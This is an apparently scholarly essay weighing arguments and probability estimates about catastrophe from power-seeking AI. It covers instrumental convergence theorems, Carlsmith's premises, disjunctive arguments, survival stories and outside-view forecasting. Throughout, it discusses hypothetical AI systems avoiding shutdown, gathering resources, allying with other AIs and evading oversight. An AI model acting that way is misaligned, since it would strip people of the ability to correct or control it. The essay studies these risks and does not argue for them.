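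### From useful power to catastrophe

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that people often treat as one:

1. Power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
2. A wide range of agents would be likely to pursue power.
3. They would be likely to pursue so much of it that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently and catastrophically lose its power.

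Thorstad argues that only the third claim can support a prediction of catastrophe. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Most people want some money, but few would rob a bank for it, and hardly anyone tries to rule the world.

Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that Bostrom's version of the first claim depends on what it means to "promote" a goal, and doubts that existing accounts of promotion support the frightening conclusion.

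Thorstad thinks Turner and colleagues' theorem falls well short of proving the third claim. The theorem shows that many agents would avoid shutdown, but an agent could do that without taking over the world. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal agents would also gather resources at other agents' expense.

He also shows that the theorem's prediction is easy to reverse. He replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the AI counts sheep and from which it can never return. If Dreamland has 97 states where the agent could settle and the rest of the world has three, an agent with random rewards enters Dreamland 97% of the time. So either the danger has an easy solution, or the number of states is a poor guide to what an AI would do.

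The best reply is that an AI built to act in the outside world would care about what happens there, and would regard all 97 dreams as much the same. This is plausible, but it assumes we know something about the AI's goals. If we do, we can also ask whether those goals include concern for people.

Thorstad's last objection is that we learn little about an agent by shuffling its values. Suppose he can help an old lady across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her, and he values these at 1, −100, −150 and −500. Three-quarters of the ways to rearrange those numbers make a crime the best option, just as three-quarters of the arrangements in the small example favour avoiding shutdown. Adding more crimes to the list would raise the share, but it wouldn't make Thorstad more dangerous. His values came from his genes and upbringing, which could not easily have produced the rearranged versions.

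Defenders can reply that the bank example assumes what they doubt, because scruples keep Thorstad from robbing banks and a random utility function would be very unlikely to include them. Tarsney adds that even a 50% chance of the first superintelligence seeking power would be more than enough to worry about. That is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't show that a good outcome is improbable.

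### What the theorems assume about where goals come from

Turner and colleagues define "most" by counting every arrangement of rewards equally, but they point out that some arrangements may be more likely than others because designers try to specify good rewards. Tarsney and Gallow use similarly even-handed distributions. Tarsney says he has given no argument for treating the goals of real AI systems as random.

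The small example shows how much depends on this. Suppose training has a probability $q$ of producing an agent that accepts shutdown, and otherwise produces one with random goals. Then:

$$P(\text{avoids shutdown}) = (1-q) \times \frac{n}{n+1}$$

If $q$ is 0.9, three alternatives to shutdown give a probability of 7.5%, and 999 alternatives give just under 10%. The probability never exceeds $1-q$, however many alternatives there are. The theorems concern the second factor and provide no estimate of $q$.

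One way to defend the theorems is to apply them only to the values that training leaves undecided. Rewards in training may shape how an AI values the situations it has met, but an AI that has never had a real chance to escape human control might value escape in many different ways. Krakovna and Kramar try to extend the results to trained agents in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023). Any such extension needs an assumption about how an AI's values carry over from familiar situations to new ones. If they carry over predictably, as a person's honesty in small matters may carry over to large ones, the values that training leaves undecided could be far from random.

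Training could also make power-seeking more common than it would be among random agents. Turner's dissertation describes a possible future in which AI systems learn to value staying alive, gaining resources and forming alliances with other AIs, because these helped them complete their tasks in training. Such an AI would want power for its own sake, whatever its other goals.

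## Whether survival or catastrophe needs more things to go one way

An AI with a strong reason to seek power can cause a catastrophe only if somebody builds it, lets it act in the world and then fails to stop it. Some people conclude that catastrophe is unlikely because so many things have to go wrong. Others list the things that have to go right for people to survive, and conclude that survival is unlikely. Both groups multiply probabilities, and they can reach opposite conclusions from the same numbers.

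### Six steps to catastrophe

In 2021 Carlsmith divided the path to catastrophe by 2070 into six premises and gave each a probability that assumes the earlier premises are true. Thorstad treats this argument as a leading version of the case for worrying about power-seeking AI.

| Premise | Probability | A reason it might be false |
|---|---|---|
| People can afford to build powerful AI that makes plans and understands what power would gain it | 65% | Progress might be slower |
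| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | Specialised systems that don't plan might do most jobs |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | Testing might expose most misaligned systems |
| Some misaligned systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | Smaller failures might warn people first |
| This grows until almost everyone has permanently lost power | 40% | People might act after the first disasters |
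| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | The AI systems might create a good future |

The result is:

$$0.65 \times 0.80 \times 0.40 \times 0.65 \times 0.40 \times 0.95 \approx 0.05$$

Carlsmith was unsure of these numbers. Using low or high values for the premises gave him answers between about 1% and 40%, and in May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Someone who assumes that superhuman AI will arrive can set the first two premises to 100%, and the other four multiply to about 10%.

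He regarded the 5% as a minimum, because a catastrophe could happen even if some of the six premises were false. For example, somebody might build a dangerous system out of curiosity even if there were little money in it. *Eli's review of Is power-seeking AI an existential risk* raises the separate worry that the argument is about how people might avoid a catastrophe rather than how they might reach a state in which one is extremely unlikely. People who reach 2070 unharmed could still be in danger in 2071.

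### A list of things that must go right

In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022), Soares argues that survival is a small target, and puts the chance of ruin from misaligned AI in our lifetimes above 90%. By "disjunctive" he means that any one of several failures would be enough to cause ruin. He was frustrated that people thought he saw disaster as the small target, one that humanity would somehow hit.

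His requirements include at least one leading organisation with a workable plan for using AI to prevent disaster and enough time to carry it out, which probably means a lead of several years or unusually cautious rivals. That organisation must also be able to tell real solutions from fake ones under great pressure, and keep its technology from leaking. Alignment researchers must see every lethal problem early enough to solve it, and do much of the work before they have a powerful AI to study.

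Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, sort the ways AI could kill almost everyone into five types, according to whether a state, an institution, an individual, an AI or nobody intends the killing. They point out that survival requires preventing all five, which is true by definition, even if all five are very improbable. If the five dangers are independent, the total risk is about 5% when each has a 1% chance and about 67% when each has a 20% chance.

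In *The Economics of p(doom)*, the economists Growiec and Prettner (2026) make a similar point about specifying an AI's goals. They call it the "Anna Karenina principle", meaning that there is one way to get the goals right and there are many ways to get them wrong. As with counts of possible goals, the number of ways to fail doesn't determine how likely failure is.

### The same numbers in both directions

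Suppose there are six independent steps, all equally likely to happen. The table shows the chance of catastrophe if catastrophe needs all six steps, and the chance of catastrophe if survival needs all six.

| Chance of each step | Catastrophe needs all six | Survival needs all six |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 5% | 95% |
| 80% | 26% | 74% |
| 95% | 74% | 26% |

A person who would say "60%" about almost anything can therefore end up at 5% or 95%, depending only on which list they were given.

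Probability theory gives no reason to prefer a list of things catastrophe needs over a list of ways to avoid it. If catastrophe needs six things to happen, there are six ways to avoid it, because the failure of any one is enough to prevent it. Carlsmith rewrote his own argument as a list of ways to be safe and got a 95% chance of avoiding catastrophe, which matches his original estimate. But he was deliberately keeping his answers consistent, and someone who saw only one of the lists might have answered differently.

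### The multiple-stage fallacy

In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination. He gave Trump a 50% chance at each, for a combined chance of about 2%. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of them. Silver's method implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets put his chance of the nomination at about 75%, and he won it.

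Yudkowsky's *The multiple stage fallacy* uses this case to describe three mistakes. When people estimate the probability of a later stage, they forget to assume that all the earlier ones have gone well, or they assume it but don't adjust their estimate enough. They overlook other routes to the same result. And they prefer moderate probabilities, so anyone can make an event look improbable by dividing it into enough stages. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* adds that Silver's sixth stage, a fight at the party convention, never took place, because Trump already had enough delegates.

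Trump's victory alone is weak evidence against Silver's method, since events with a 2% chance sometimes happen. The gap between 25% and 75% is stronger evidence. Silver had imagined Trump reaching the fifth stage without considering how popular he would have to be to get that far.

Yudkowsky's advice is never to reason in this way. Jeff Kaufman, whose estimate of the chances of reviving frozen bodies Yudkowsky had criticised, replied that he had already assumed success at each earlier stage and that he knew of only one likely route. He wanted to see more examples of people using the method, and whether it had helped them, before anyone called it a fallacy. The multiplication itself is certainly correct. For any events $A_1$ to $A_n$:

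$$P(A_1 \text{ and } \ldots \text{ and } A_n) = P(A_1)\, P(A_2 \mid A_1) \cdots P(A_n \mid A_1, \ldots, A_{n-1})$$

The mistakes come from the numbers that people put into it.

Carlsmith discussed all three problems in his own report. To check whether the number of premises mattered, he reduced his argument to three, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. This isn't a very demanding test, because he already knew the longer version's result.

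The same mistakes can make survival look too unlikely. A pessimist can keep adding things that must go right, give each a moderate probability and push the chance of survival towards zero. In *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage*, TFD describes a version in which someone lists many routes to an event and slightly overestimates the probability of each. If ten independent dangers each have a 2% chance of happening, the chance of at least one happening is 18%. Someone who guesses 7% for each will put it at 52%. TFD notes that people rarely write this calculation down and just call the case "disjunctive", so nobody can check the overestimates.

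### When one success makes the next more likely

Soares expected this objection and agrees that his requirements are correlated, because a world that solves one of these problems is probably competent enough to solve others. The chance of survival is therefore higher than the product of the separate chances.

A simple model shows how large the effect can be. Suppose six things must go right, and there is an even chance that humanity is competent. If it is, each thing has a 95% chance of going right, and if it isn't, 25%. Each thing then has a 60% chance on average, and multiplying six of those gives 5%. But the true chance that all six go right is:

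$$0.5 \times 0.95^6 + 0.5 \times 0.25^6 \approx 0.37$$

The chance is nearly eight times as high because each success is evidence that humanity is competent. The first thing has a 60% chance of going right, the second has an 80% chance if the first did, and the last has a 95% chance if all the others did. Adding a hundred more requirements would hardly lower the chance if a competent humanity were almost certain to meet them all.

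Correlation can also raise Carlsmith's estimate. Governments that let companies release a misaligned AI may also be the kind that fail to respond to the first trillion dollars of damage. In general, positive correlation makes it more likely that everything on a list will happen, whether the list leads to survival or catastrophe.

Soares still expects ruin, because he thinks humanity is very unlikely to be competent enough. He points out that the American government responded to COVID-19 by banning private testing and confiscating protective equipment that states had bought, and he doubts that a warning from AI would produce a better response. Carlsmith gives more hopeful examples. Nuclear accidents greatly slowed reactor construction, though that may have been harmful, and people have largely avoided human cloning. So Soares's estimate of over 90% depends much more on his judgment of humanity's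 competence than on the number of items in his list.

### Four survival stories

Most arguments of this kind begin with a story about disaster, which critics then call speculative. In *AI Survival Stories* (2025), Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne begin with stories about survival and ask whether those are any less speculative. They use "doom" to mean that over the next few thousand years AI causes human extinction, a drastic fall in population, or the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices. A world governed by AI would not count if people were still free to run their own lives.

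They describe four ways to avoid doom, each with its own problems:

- **Technical plateau.** Scientists never find out how to build AI powerful enough to threaten humanity. But AI may soon help to improve itself, and even millions of AI systems no cleverer than people could be dangerous if they controlled weapons and much of the economy.
- **Cultural plateau.** Humanity bans such AI. But each country and company gains by continuing while the others stop. An accident might persuade everyone, as the Hindenburg disaster ended the use of airships, yet cars kill over a million people a year and nobody has banned them.
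- **Alignment.** Powerful AI has no wish to destroy people. It would only need to be indifferent, but AI built to help one company beat another will have goals that conflict with some people's interests, and it may compete with everyone for resources.
- **Oversight.** People detect and disable any AI that plans to destroy them. But inspectors and shutdown switches sometimes fail, and small risks add up.

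The chance that oversight fails depends heavily on the period considered. If the yearly risk of a fatal failure is 0.1%, the chance of at least one is 63% over a thousand years but only about 7% over 75 years.

Cappelen and colleagues compare the stories to four coins that humanity tosses in turn, stopping as soon as one lands heads. Doom happens only if all four land tails. The probability of doom is the product of each story's chance of failing, given that the earlier ones have failed. The last column below leaves out the two plateaus to give the probability of doom if very powerful AI arrives.

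| View | Chance that each story succeeds, in the order above | Doom | Doom if powerful AI arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimist | 10%, 10%, 10%, 10% | 66% | 81% |
| Puts most hope in a ban | 5%, 30%, 20%, 10% | 48% | 72% |
| Puts most hope in alignment | 10%, 20%, 50%, 40% | 22% | 30% |
| Moderate optimist | 50%, 50%, 50%, 50% | 6% | 25% |
| Strong optimist | 90%, 90%, 90%, 90% | 0.01% | 1% |

The pessimist's probability of doom is 6,561 times the strong optimist's, though their guesses about each chance of success differ only ninefold. The moderate optimist's 6% looks less reassuring in the last column, because four-fifths of their confidence in survival came from the hope that powerful AI would never exist.

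Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the risk is at least about 5%. Someone who gives the two plateaus a combined 80% chance would need to be more than 75% confident in alignment or oversight to get below that figure. They think the problems with each story make such confidence hard to justify. But their four headings are broad, and "alignment" alone includes AI that leaves for space, AI that keeps people in a kind of wildlife refuge and AI that people worship. Listing each of these separately, with its own probability, might lead readers to a much lower estimate of the risk, by the mechanism that TFD describes.

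In a reply, Kate Vredenburgh of the London School of Economics argues that the model makes safety look too easy. One story coming true may not be enough to prevent disaster if the danger builds up gradually. Banks became more fragile for years before the financial crisis, with no single bank in control of events, and the widespread use of AI could weaken many institutions in the same way even if technical progress stopped. If the moderate optimist's estimates for all four stories are right, but disaster still happens one time in ten even when a story comes true, the chance of doom rises from 6% to 16%.

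### Being unsure of every step

*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, a 2022 essay by Alex Bates, uses Carlsmith's six premises to argue that the risk of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI is probably lower than most people think. Bates surveyed people about the premises and combined their answers into many artificial forecasts. The risk is below 3% in more than half of these forecasts, and the essay's best estimate is 1.6%.

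To see the effect in a simple case, suppose there are two steps, and the true chance of each is either 10% or 90%, but we have no idea which. There are four equally likely cases, in which the chance that both steps happen is 1%, 9%, 9% or 81%. The average is 25%, just as if each step had a 50% chance, but in three of the four cases the risk is below 10%. When there are many steps, the risk can be very high only if nearly every step is likely, so uncertainty about the steps produces many low-risk cases and a few extremely risky ones.

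Critics accepted this but objected to the 1.6%, which is a geometric mean of the odds. As in Freitas-Groff's estimates, this kind of mean gives very low figures a lot of influence. In the two-step example it gives about 13%. If we faced many such situations, both steps would happen in 25% of them, and anyone who bet as though the figure were 13% would lose money. The ordinary average of Bates's forecasts is nearly 10%.

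One commenter showed the problem using only the essay's results, which include a 7.6% chance of living in a world where the risk is above 35%. That alone contributes at least $0.076 \times 0.35$, or about 2.7%, to the total risk, so the total can't be 1.6%.

Geometric means have better support as a way to combine the opinions of equally well-informed people, and Bates was working from a survey. But a single answer of 0% would still make the mean zero. Bates cared more about the spread of results than about any average. If the yearly risk of an electrical fire in a house is either 1% or 50%, depending on who did the wiring, the owner should find out who did it before deciding whether to move.

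Another commenter objected that the essay considered only one model, in which catastrophe needs every step, and guessed that a list like Soares's would have produced a much higher estimate. The two-step example supports that guess. If survival needs both steps, its average chance is still 25%, but it is below 10% in three of the four cases, so the typical risk of catastrophe is above 90%. When the steps are uncertain, an outcome that needs all of them looks unlikely in the typical case.

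### Whether one framing is more natural

A list of steps is a chain only if every step is necessary, and neither list fully meets that test. Carlsmith accepts that catastrophe could come by other routes. Soares accepts that some of his requirements could replace others, since a very good technical solution might make up for poor cooperation between countries.

They also disagree about which steps need listing. In a comment, titotal pointed out that Soares never states the premise that an early misaligned AI would defeat humanity. Rob Bensinger, who helped edit the post, defended that assumption by arguing that human intelligence is easy to surpass. In the board game Go, only about a year passed between an AI's first win against a professional and the last time a professional beat the best AI. A war against humanity would differ from Go in many ways, and Carlsmith gives only a 40% chance that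 AI systems that have already done a trillion dollars of damage would go on to disempower everyone.

Setting that premise to 100%, and assuming that powerful AI arrives and people want to build it, raises the result of Carlsmith's calculation from 5% to 25%. That is still far below 90%, mostly because he gave a 40% chance that alignment is difficult enough to matter, whereas Soares starts by assuming that it is.

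Whether it seems natural to list what must go right or what must go wrong depends largely on whether people could recover from a serious mistake. If they could, catastrophe would require repeated failures, so it makes sense to treat safety as the default and ask what would have to go wrong. It makes more sense to ask what would have to go right if the first serious failure would leave nobody able to correct it, because safeguards would then have to work from the start. The choice of list therefore already assumes an answer about recovery, and multiplying the probabilities of the steps can't resolve that disagreement.

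## Whether past cases are a guide when the causes are new

People have recovered from most of their past mistakes, so someone taking the outside view might expect them to recover from mistakes with AI too. Psychologists have good evidence that looking at past cases improves many forecasts. But that evidence comes from forecasts about textbook projects, homework and world politics, where the next case usually has much the same causes as the last.

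### What the experiments tested

In *Beware the ‘inside view’*, Kahneman describes a team he assembled in Israel in the 1970s to write a school textbook on decision-making. After about a year, he asked everyone to write down how long a finished draft would take, and the answers ran from eighteen months to two and a half years. He then asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had fared from that stage. The expert said about 40% had never finished and the rest had needed another seven to ten years. Until then, the expert had not connected this record with his own forecast, which was as hopeful as everyone else's. The team finished eight years later.

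Kahneman and Lovallo (1993) argue in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* that people tend to treat each problem as unique and neglect the statistics of the past. Kahneman doesn't regard his own story as proof, and calls the accuracy of the expert's figures "surely a fluke". He also treats a base rate as a starting point. For example, someone guessing a New York woman's height should begin with the city's average for women, then guess higher on learning that her son plays centre for his school basketball team.

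Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) provide better evidence in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*. They asked psychology students when they would hand in their theses. On average the students expected to need 33.9 days and took 55.5, and fewer than a third finished by the date they had predicted. Just over half finished later than the date they had predicted if everything went as badly as possible. Their forecasts were still informative, since the students who expected to take longest generally did.

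In another experiment, 123 students had one or two weeks to complete a computer assignment that took about an hour. Some first recalled when they had finished similar work. Others also worked out when they would finish this assignment if they followed the same pattern, and described how that might happen.

| Before predicting, students... | Predicted days | Actual days | Finished by the predicted time | Average error in days |
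|---|---|---|---|---|
| Received no special instructions | 5.5 | 6.8 | 29% | 1.8 |
| Recalled past assignments | 5.3 | 6.3 | 38% | 2.0 |
| Recalled them and applied them to this one | 7.0 | 7.0 | 60% | 1.9 |

Applying their past experience removed the students' optimism but didn't make their predictions more accurate. They were about as likely to guess too late as too early, and still missed by about two days. If they had predicted exactly what they remembered from the past, they would have guessed too late, because they remembered finishing earlier assignments about a day before the deadline but finished this one roughly three to five days before it.

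Tetlock's evidence comes from forecasting tournaments sponsored by the American intelligence agencies. A typical question was whether the United Nations General Assembly would recognise a Palestinian state by the end of September 2011. His team gave some forecasters less than an hour of training, which began with how to find comparable cases and their base rates. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, report that the training improved accuracy by 6 to 11%. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, forecasts were also more accurate when people said they had used comparison classes. The training also covered other skills, and Chang and colleagues left it to later research to determine which parts helped most.

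All these questions had answers within months or a few years, and most had many close precedents. The student experiments also tested for one particular error, optimism about one's own plans. None of this shows how well base rates work for an event without close precedents.

### The singularity as the next jump in growth

Hanson applied the method to the singularity in *Outside View of Singularity* (2008). He complained that nearly everyone who wrote about it imagined in detail how it would happen, and he proposed looking instead at earlier times when growth suddenly became much faster.

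| What was growing | When it began | Time to double | Number of doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | About 550 million years ago | 34 million years | 16 |
| Hunting and gathering | About 2 million years ago | 230,000 years | 9 |
| Farming | About 10,000 years ago | 900 years | 7 |
| Industry | In the past few centuries | 15 years | 10 by 2008 |

In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, also from 2008, Hanson used this series to predict another jump. The jump is already overdue if the industrial era lasts for as many doublings as hunting or farming did, and should come around 2075 if it lasts for as many as the growth of brains did. Farming grew about 250 times as fast as hunting, and industry about 60 times as fast as farming. He wrote that a similar jump would make the world economy double every week to month. He thought the most likely cause was machines that could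 do most human mental work.

The arithmetic gives a slower result. Dividing 15 years by 250 gives about three weeks, and dividing it by 60 gives three months. The faster range fits better with a model that Hanson (1998) set out in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* and later revised. In that model the economy is still partway through the change from farming to industry, and industry's own doubling time is 6.3 years. If $T$ is the present doubling time and the next jump halves it $d$ times, then:

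$$T_{\text{next}} = \frac{T}{2^{d}}$$

Earlier jumps halved the doubling time between 7.2 and 7.9 times. If the next jump halves it $d = 7.3$ times, the new doubling time is $6.3/2^{7.3}$ years, or about two weeks.

Hanson also fitted a different curve to the same history. Its average error was 1.8%, compared with 1.7% for the model he preferred, but it gave possible doubling times from under three weeks to four years. So even someone who accepts his choice of past cases can get very different forecasts from them.

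Hanson expected the next jump in growth to bring only moderate inequality, and nothing like a single AI in a basement taking over the world. His growth forecast alone doesn't show who will benefit, but he argued that the advantage of being first had shrunk with each jump, partly because people had become better at sharing ideas and more dependent on one another. Britain, for example, began the Industrial Revolution but did not gain much relative to the rest of Western Europe.

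A commenter replied that AI differs from farming and industry in ways that matter for this conclusion. Other people could easily copy a plough or a factory, but a company can keep its AI's code on its own servers. Workers who lost their jobs to machines could find other work, whereas AI might take most of the economy out of human control. Hanson's model also treats farming as largely replacing hunting, because the two competed for land and labour, while industry and farming did more to help each other. These cases therefore give one precedent for AI replacing people and one for AI helping them.

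Hanson's forecast for people is based more on economic theory than on the series. He thought human wages could rise or fall, possibly below what people could live on, and expected owners of land and machines to become enormously rich. Even a small part of that wealth would let people live comfortably. He thought robots that were well integrated into the economy would be unlikely to exterminate anyone, just as short people don't conspire to murder tall ones. But he expected the machines to be computer copies of human brains. Developers have instead built AI by training neural networks, which don't necessarily share human motives.

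### Drawing from the same barrel

Yudkowsky answered with an invented dialogue, *The Outside View's Domain* (2008). Plato argues that death follows life as sleep follows waking, so the dead must return to life. When his opponent, Phaecrinon, objects that death and sleep are different, Plato accuses him of taking the inside view. Phaecrinon replies that a candle also burns out, and nobody expects it to light itself again the next day. Both men can claim to be taking the outside view, and neither can show that his comparison is the right one.

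Yudkowsky accepts the evidence about ordinary projects. In *Planning Fallacy*, he advises people to ask how long similar projects took and to ignore whatever seems special about their own. But he thinks this works because the same causes operate each time. Engineers successfully use the inside view, which means predicting from the details of the case itself, when they understand all the parts of something new. They did this with the first spacecraft to land on the Moon, which had no successful predecessors.

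His main worry about Hanson's series was that it extends a trend past a change in what caused it. His example was Moore's law, the observation that computing power doubles every couple of years or less. Human engineers design the chips. If minds that thought a million times faster took over the work, he would expect progress to speed up, regardless of the earlier trend. He did not claim to know by how much, and called this kind of reasoning a "weak inside view".

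A reader objected that computers already helped to design chips, and that progress had not sped up because each generation of chips was harder to design than the last. The reader added that people who trusted the graph had done better than people who thought they understood it. Yudkowsky couldn't see how to settle the disagreement. He found it absurd that vastly faster minds would make progress at the old rate, but he had no historical case in which the two methods had clearly been tested against each other.

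Hanson replied that he had said only that people neglect outside views, not that these views are always best. He saw no sharp line beyond which comparisons become useless. He argued that two things can be compared if they share some useful feature, and that social scientists often find such features without knowing the detailed causes. He was also less sure of his series than his critics supposed, and gave a chance of between a quarter and a half that it would not continue in roughly the same way.

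### Reference class tennis

In *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter* (2010), Yudkowsky objected to reference class tennis, in which each side proposes the class that suits it. If he had to play, he said, he would choose the origin of life and the arrival of human design rather than growth jumps or failed prophecies. In his view, the two events changed what could happen so much that anyone expecting business as usual would have looked foolish.

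Each reference class implies a different future, and whatever happens, someone will be able to say they chose the right class. If one AI rapidly improves itself, the singularity will look like the origin of life. If the whole economy speeds up, it will look like the Industrial Revolution, and if nothing happens, it will look like a failed prophecy. To know beforehand which class is right, forecasters would already need to know most of what they are trying to predict.

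Hanson answered this objection in 2008 by saying that people always find reasons why their own case is exceptional. Before the dot-com crash, investors said the old rules didn't apply to internet companies. Buehler and colleagues found a similar habit among students, who blamed their own late work on more temporary and specific causes than their friends' late work.

This is a good reason to distrust the feeling that a case is special, but it doesn't show that no case is special. If people say "this time is different" as often when it's false as when it's true, the remark isn't evidence either way, and we have to examine the difference they point to. A student who discounts what happened last time because a computer broke has a weak reason, since something else may break this time. The claim that no earlier invention could make its own plans is a much better reason to doubt a comparison with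 earlier inventions.

Yudkowsky later proposed that if a new case differs from the members of a class more than they differ from one another, the comparison is only an analogy. Comparing one person's Christmas shopping this year with their shopping in past years easily passes this test. Hanson's series is harder to judge, because the growth of animal brains and the growth of factories already differ so much that AI might fit in among them. But a class with only four members that vary this much can't support a precise prediction.

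In *The Outside View isn't magic* (2017), Stuart Armstrong suspects that Hanson's pattern is a coincidence. He thinks each jump has its own local explanation, and that newly discovered documents about the Industrial Revolution would not change anyone's view of how farming began. A commenter replies that a large enough discovery might, and that several of the jumps may have happened because ideas began to spread in new ways. If so, those jumps share a cause, and the next question is about mechanisms, namely whether AI would also change how ideas spread.

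### Using several classes at once

Freitas-Groff responds to the problem by keeping all the reference classes and looking at the spread of estimates, which in his case gave little support to the highest estimates of the risk. But the spread also depends on which classes are included, and adding bicycles, printing and refrigeration would make the risk look lower.

In 2013 Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI, recommended combining several models. In his example, a visitor choosing a restaurant in San Francisco might consider online reviews, a friend's opinion and a general liking for Asian food, and give most weight to whichever has been the best guide before. The visitor can then adjust for special facts, such as having just eaten a fruit that makes sour food taste sweet for an hour. Muehlhauser also suggested saying "an outside view" instead of "the outside view", as a reminder that there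 are others.

The weights are hard to choose, and the estimate depends on them. Suppose three classes of past cases suggest extinction risks of 50%, 5% and 0.1%. With equal weights, the average is about 18%. If the first class gets 80% of the weight and the others 10% each, the average is about 41%. If the first gets 10% and the others 45% each, it is about 7%. The visitor to San Francisco can draw on hundreds of meals to decide how much weight to give the friend's taste. Nobody has seen a singularity, so we have no similar experience to tell us which class predicts its outcome best.

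A forecaster who combines reference classes can have good reasons for weighting them differently, such as a belief that AI's intelligence matters more than its being an invention. That belief comes from an inside view, though, so combining classes doesn't avoid the argument about causes. It does make the forecaster's assumptions visible and keeps a single comparison from deciding the forecast unnoticed.

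In 2021 the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued that people had stretched the term "outside view" to cover many methods that the experiments never tested. They used it for extending a trend, deferring to experts, correcting for a suspected bias, starting from a hunch, and dismissing an idea because it sounds like science fiction. He guessed that only about 20% of uses involved a reference class. Kokotajlo did not object to most of these methods, but he wanted people to name the one they were using, so that nobody would trust it just because reference classes have a good reputation.

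One reader replied that people usually make clear which method they mean, and that most intellectuals still pay too little attention to past cases. Both points may be right, but Kokotajlo's complaint fits some of the reassuring arguments about AI well. Comparing fear of AI with fear of coffee houses, for example, is an analogy to one hand-picked case, and Tetlock's tournaments don't support that method, even if the conclusion is true.

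### When nobody understands the mechanism either

Rejecting the outside view doesn't make an inside view reliable. Phaecrinon admits that perhaps neither method will work when a process is both new and poorly understood. He would draw even a tentative conclusion from an inside view only if the reasons were extremely one-sided. Plato ends by warning that two people who agree about how something works may only be "coming to agreement on folly".

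The prediction that faster minds would speed up research nearly meets this standard, because it requires only one or two assumptions. The prediction that superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone requires several more, including assumptions about what goals training produces and whether people could correct them. Yudkowsky still considers the reasons one-sided enough to meet the standard. Hanson asked instead for a record of how well people had done when they reasoned with ideas such as "intelligence" and "self-improving".

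That record is short and not very encouraging. In 2008 Hanson thought copying brains was the best chance of building human-level AI within a century. He described Yudkowsky as expecting programmers to write an AI by hand, after which a single machine might suddenly be able to take over the world. Neither account resembles the way companies now make AI. This is a reason to doubt any forecast that depends on the details, though someone who was wrong about the method could still be right about the danger.

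Even experts who understand a mechanism well may not know how things will turn out, because they can identify a problem without knowing whether somebody will find a way round it. For decades, each new generation of computer chips ran faster than the last, until the trend broke down around 2004. A researcher working with Muehlhauser later checked whether the industry had predicted this. Engineers had identified one of the main causes, electric current leaking through tiny transistors, as early as 1974, and by 2001 industry reports were warning that progress could stall within a few years. The researcher found many warnings that the trend might end, but nobody who had predicted that it would. The industry's published targets for chip speed remained far too high until 2007.

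Narayanan and Kapoor would refuse to give a number at this point. A software architect who commented on the 2008 exchange described a more practical approach. To estimate a new project, the architect divides it into smaller and smaller parts until most of them resemble earlier work, then uses the records of that work. If a part resembles no earlier work, the most experienced people guess how long it will take, and the team allows about twice that.

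Parts of the singularity would have familiar causes. Companies have raced each other before, governments have responded to industrial accidents, and people have handed important jobs to machines. Such cases may show how people would behave while they still had control. They are much less useful for predicting what a superintelligence would want, because no past case involved one.

The best-tested finding about the outside view is that people usually finish planned projects, such as a thesis or a textbook, later than they expect, and some never finish. Making AI safe is also a planned project, so the finding applies to it fairly directly. A delay would do little harm if companies waited for the safety work to be finished before building a superintelligence, but it could be disastrous if they didn't.

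## What trained AI systems show about the odds

No past case involved a superintelligence, but developers have trained many weaker AI systems and can study how they turned out. This evidence bears on the third premise of the core argument, that nothing known selects strongly for good outcomes. Training clearly selects for something, since networks trained on addition problems learn to add when they could have memorised the examples. It is harder to tell whether training selects for goals that people could live with, and for years both sides argued about this mostly through comparisons with biology.

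### Evolution and animal breeding

Yudkowsky and Soares compare training to evolution, which favoured people who left many descendants but gave them tastes for sugar and sex instead of a wish for descendants. People now drink diet soda and use contraception, and an AI might likewise stop being helpful once it has options it never had in training.

*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, an essay replying to their book, points out that most people still want children. They usually want their own, and don't go to a sperm bank to find a genetically superior father. So people do care about something close to what evolution selected for, even though contraceptives are easy to get. This weakens the comparison, but few people have as many children as they could. If a superintelligence stayed as close to what it was trained for as people have to what evolution selected for, it might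 want some humans around, but perhaps not all eight billion.

Quintin Pope argues in *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* that evolution couldn't make our ancestors value genetic fitness directly, because they had no concept of it. AI systems, by contrast, are exposed to human values directly during training.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that evolution could change only the genome, which contains nothing an animal learns during its life, whereas training adjusts every parameter in a network. They think training is more like an upbringing than like evolution, and someone raised where everybody condemns lending money at interest will very probably condemn it too. But children may be born ready to pick up the customs around them, and a network may not be. Adjusting every parameter also helps only to the extent that the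 training signal rewards the right behavior, and developers can reward only what they can check.

Christiano prefers a comparison with animal breeding, because breeders select for the traits they want. If people bred humans to be friendly and to accept correction, he expects this would work across the present range of human behaviour. He thinks it might keep working far beyond present human abilities if the cleverest friendly people were in charge at each stage. Kraus (2025) makes a similar point in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* about engineers, who can pause training, test the result and change course, which nobody did for evolution.

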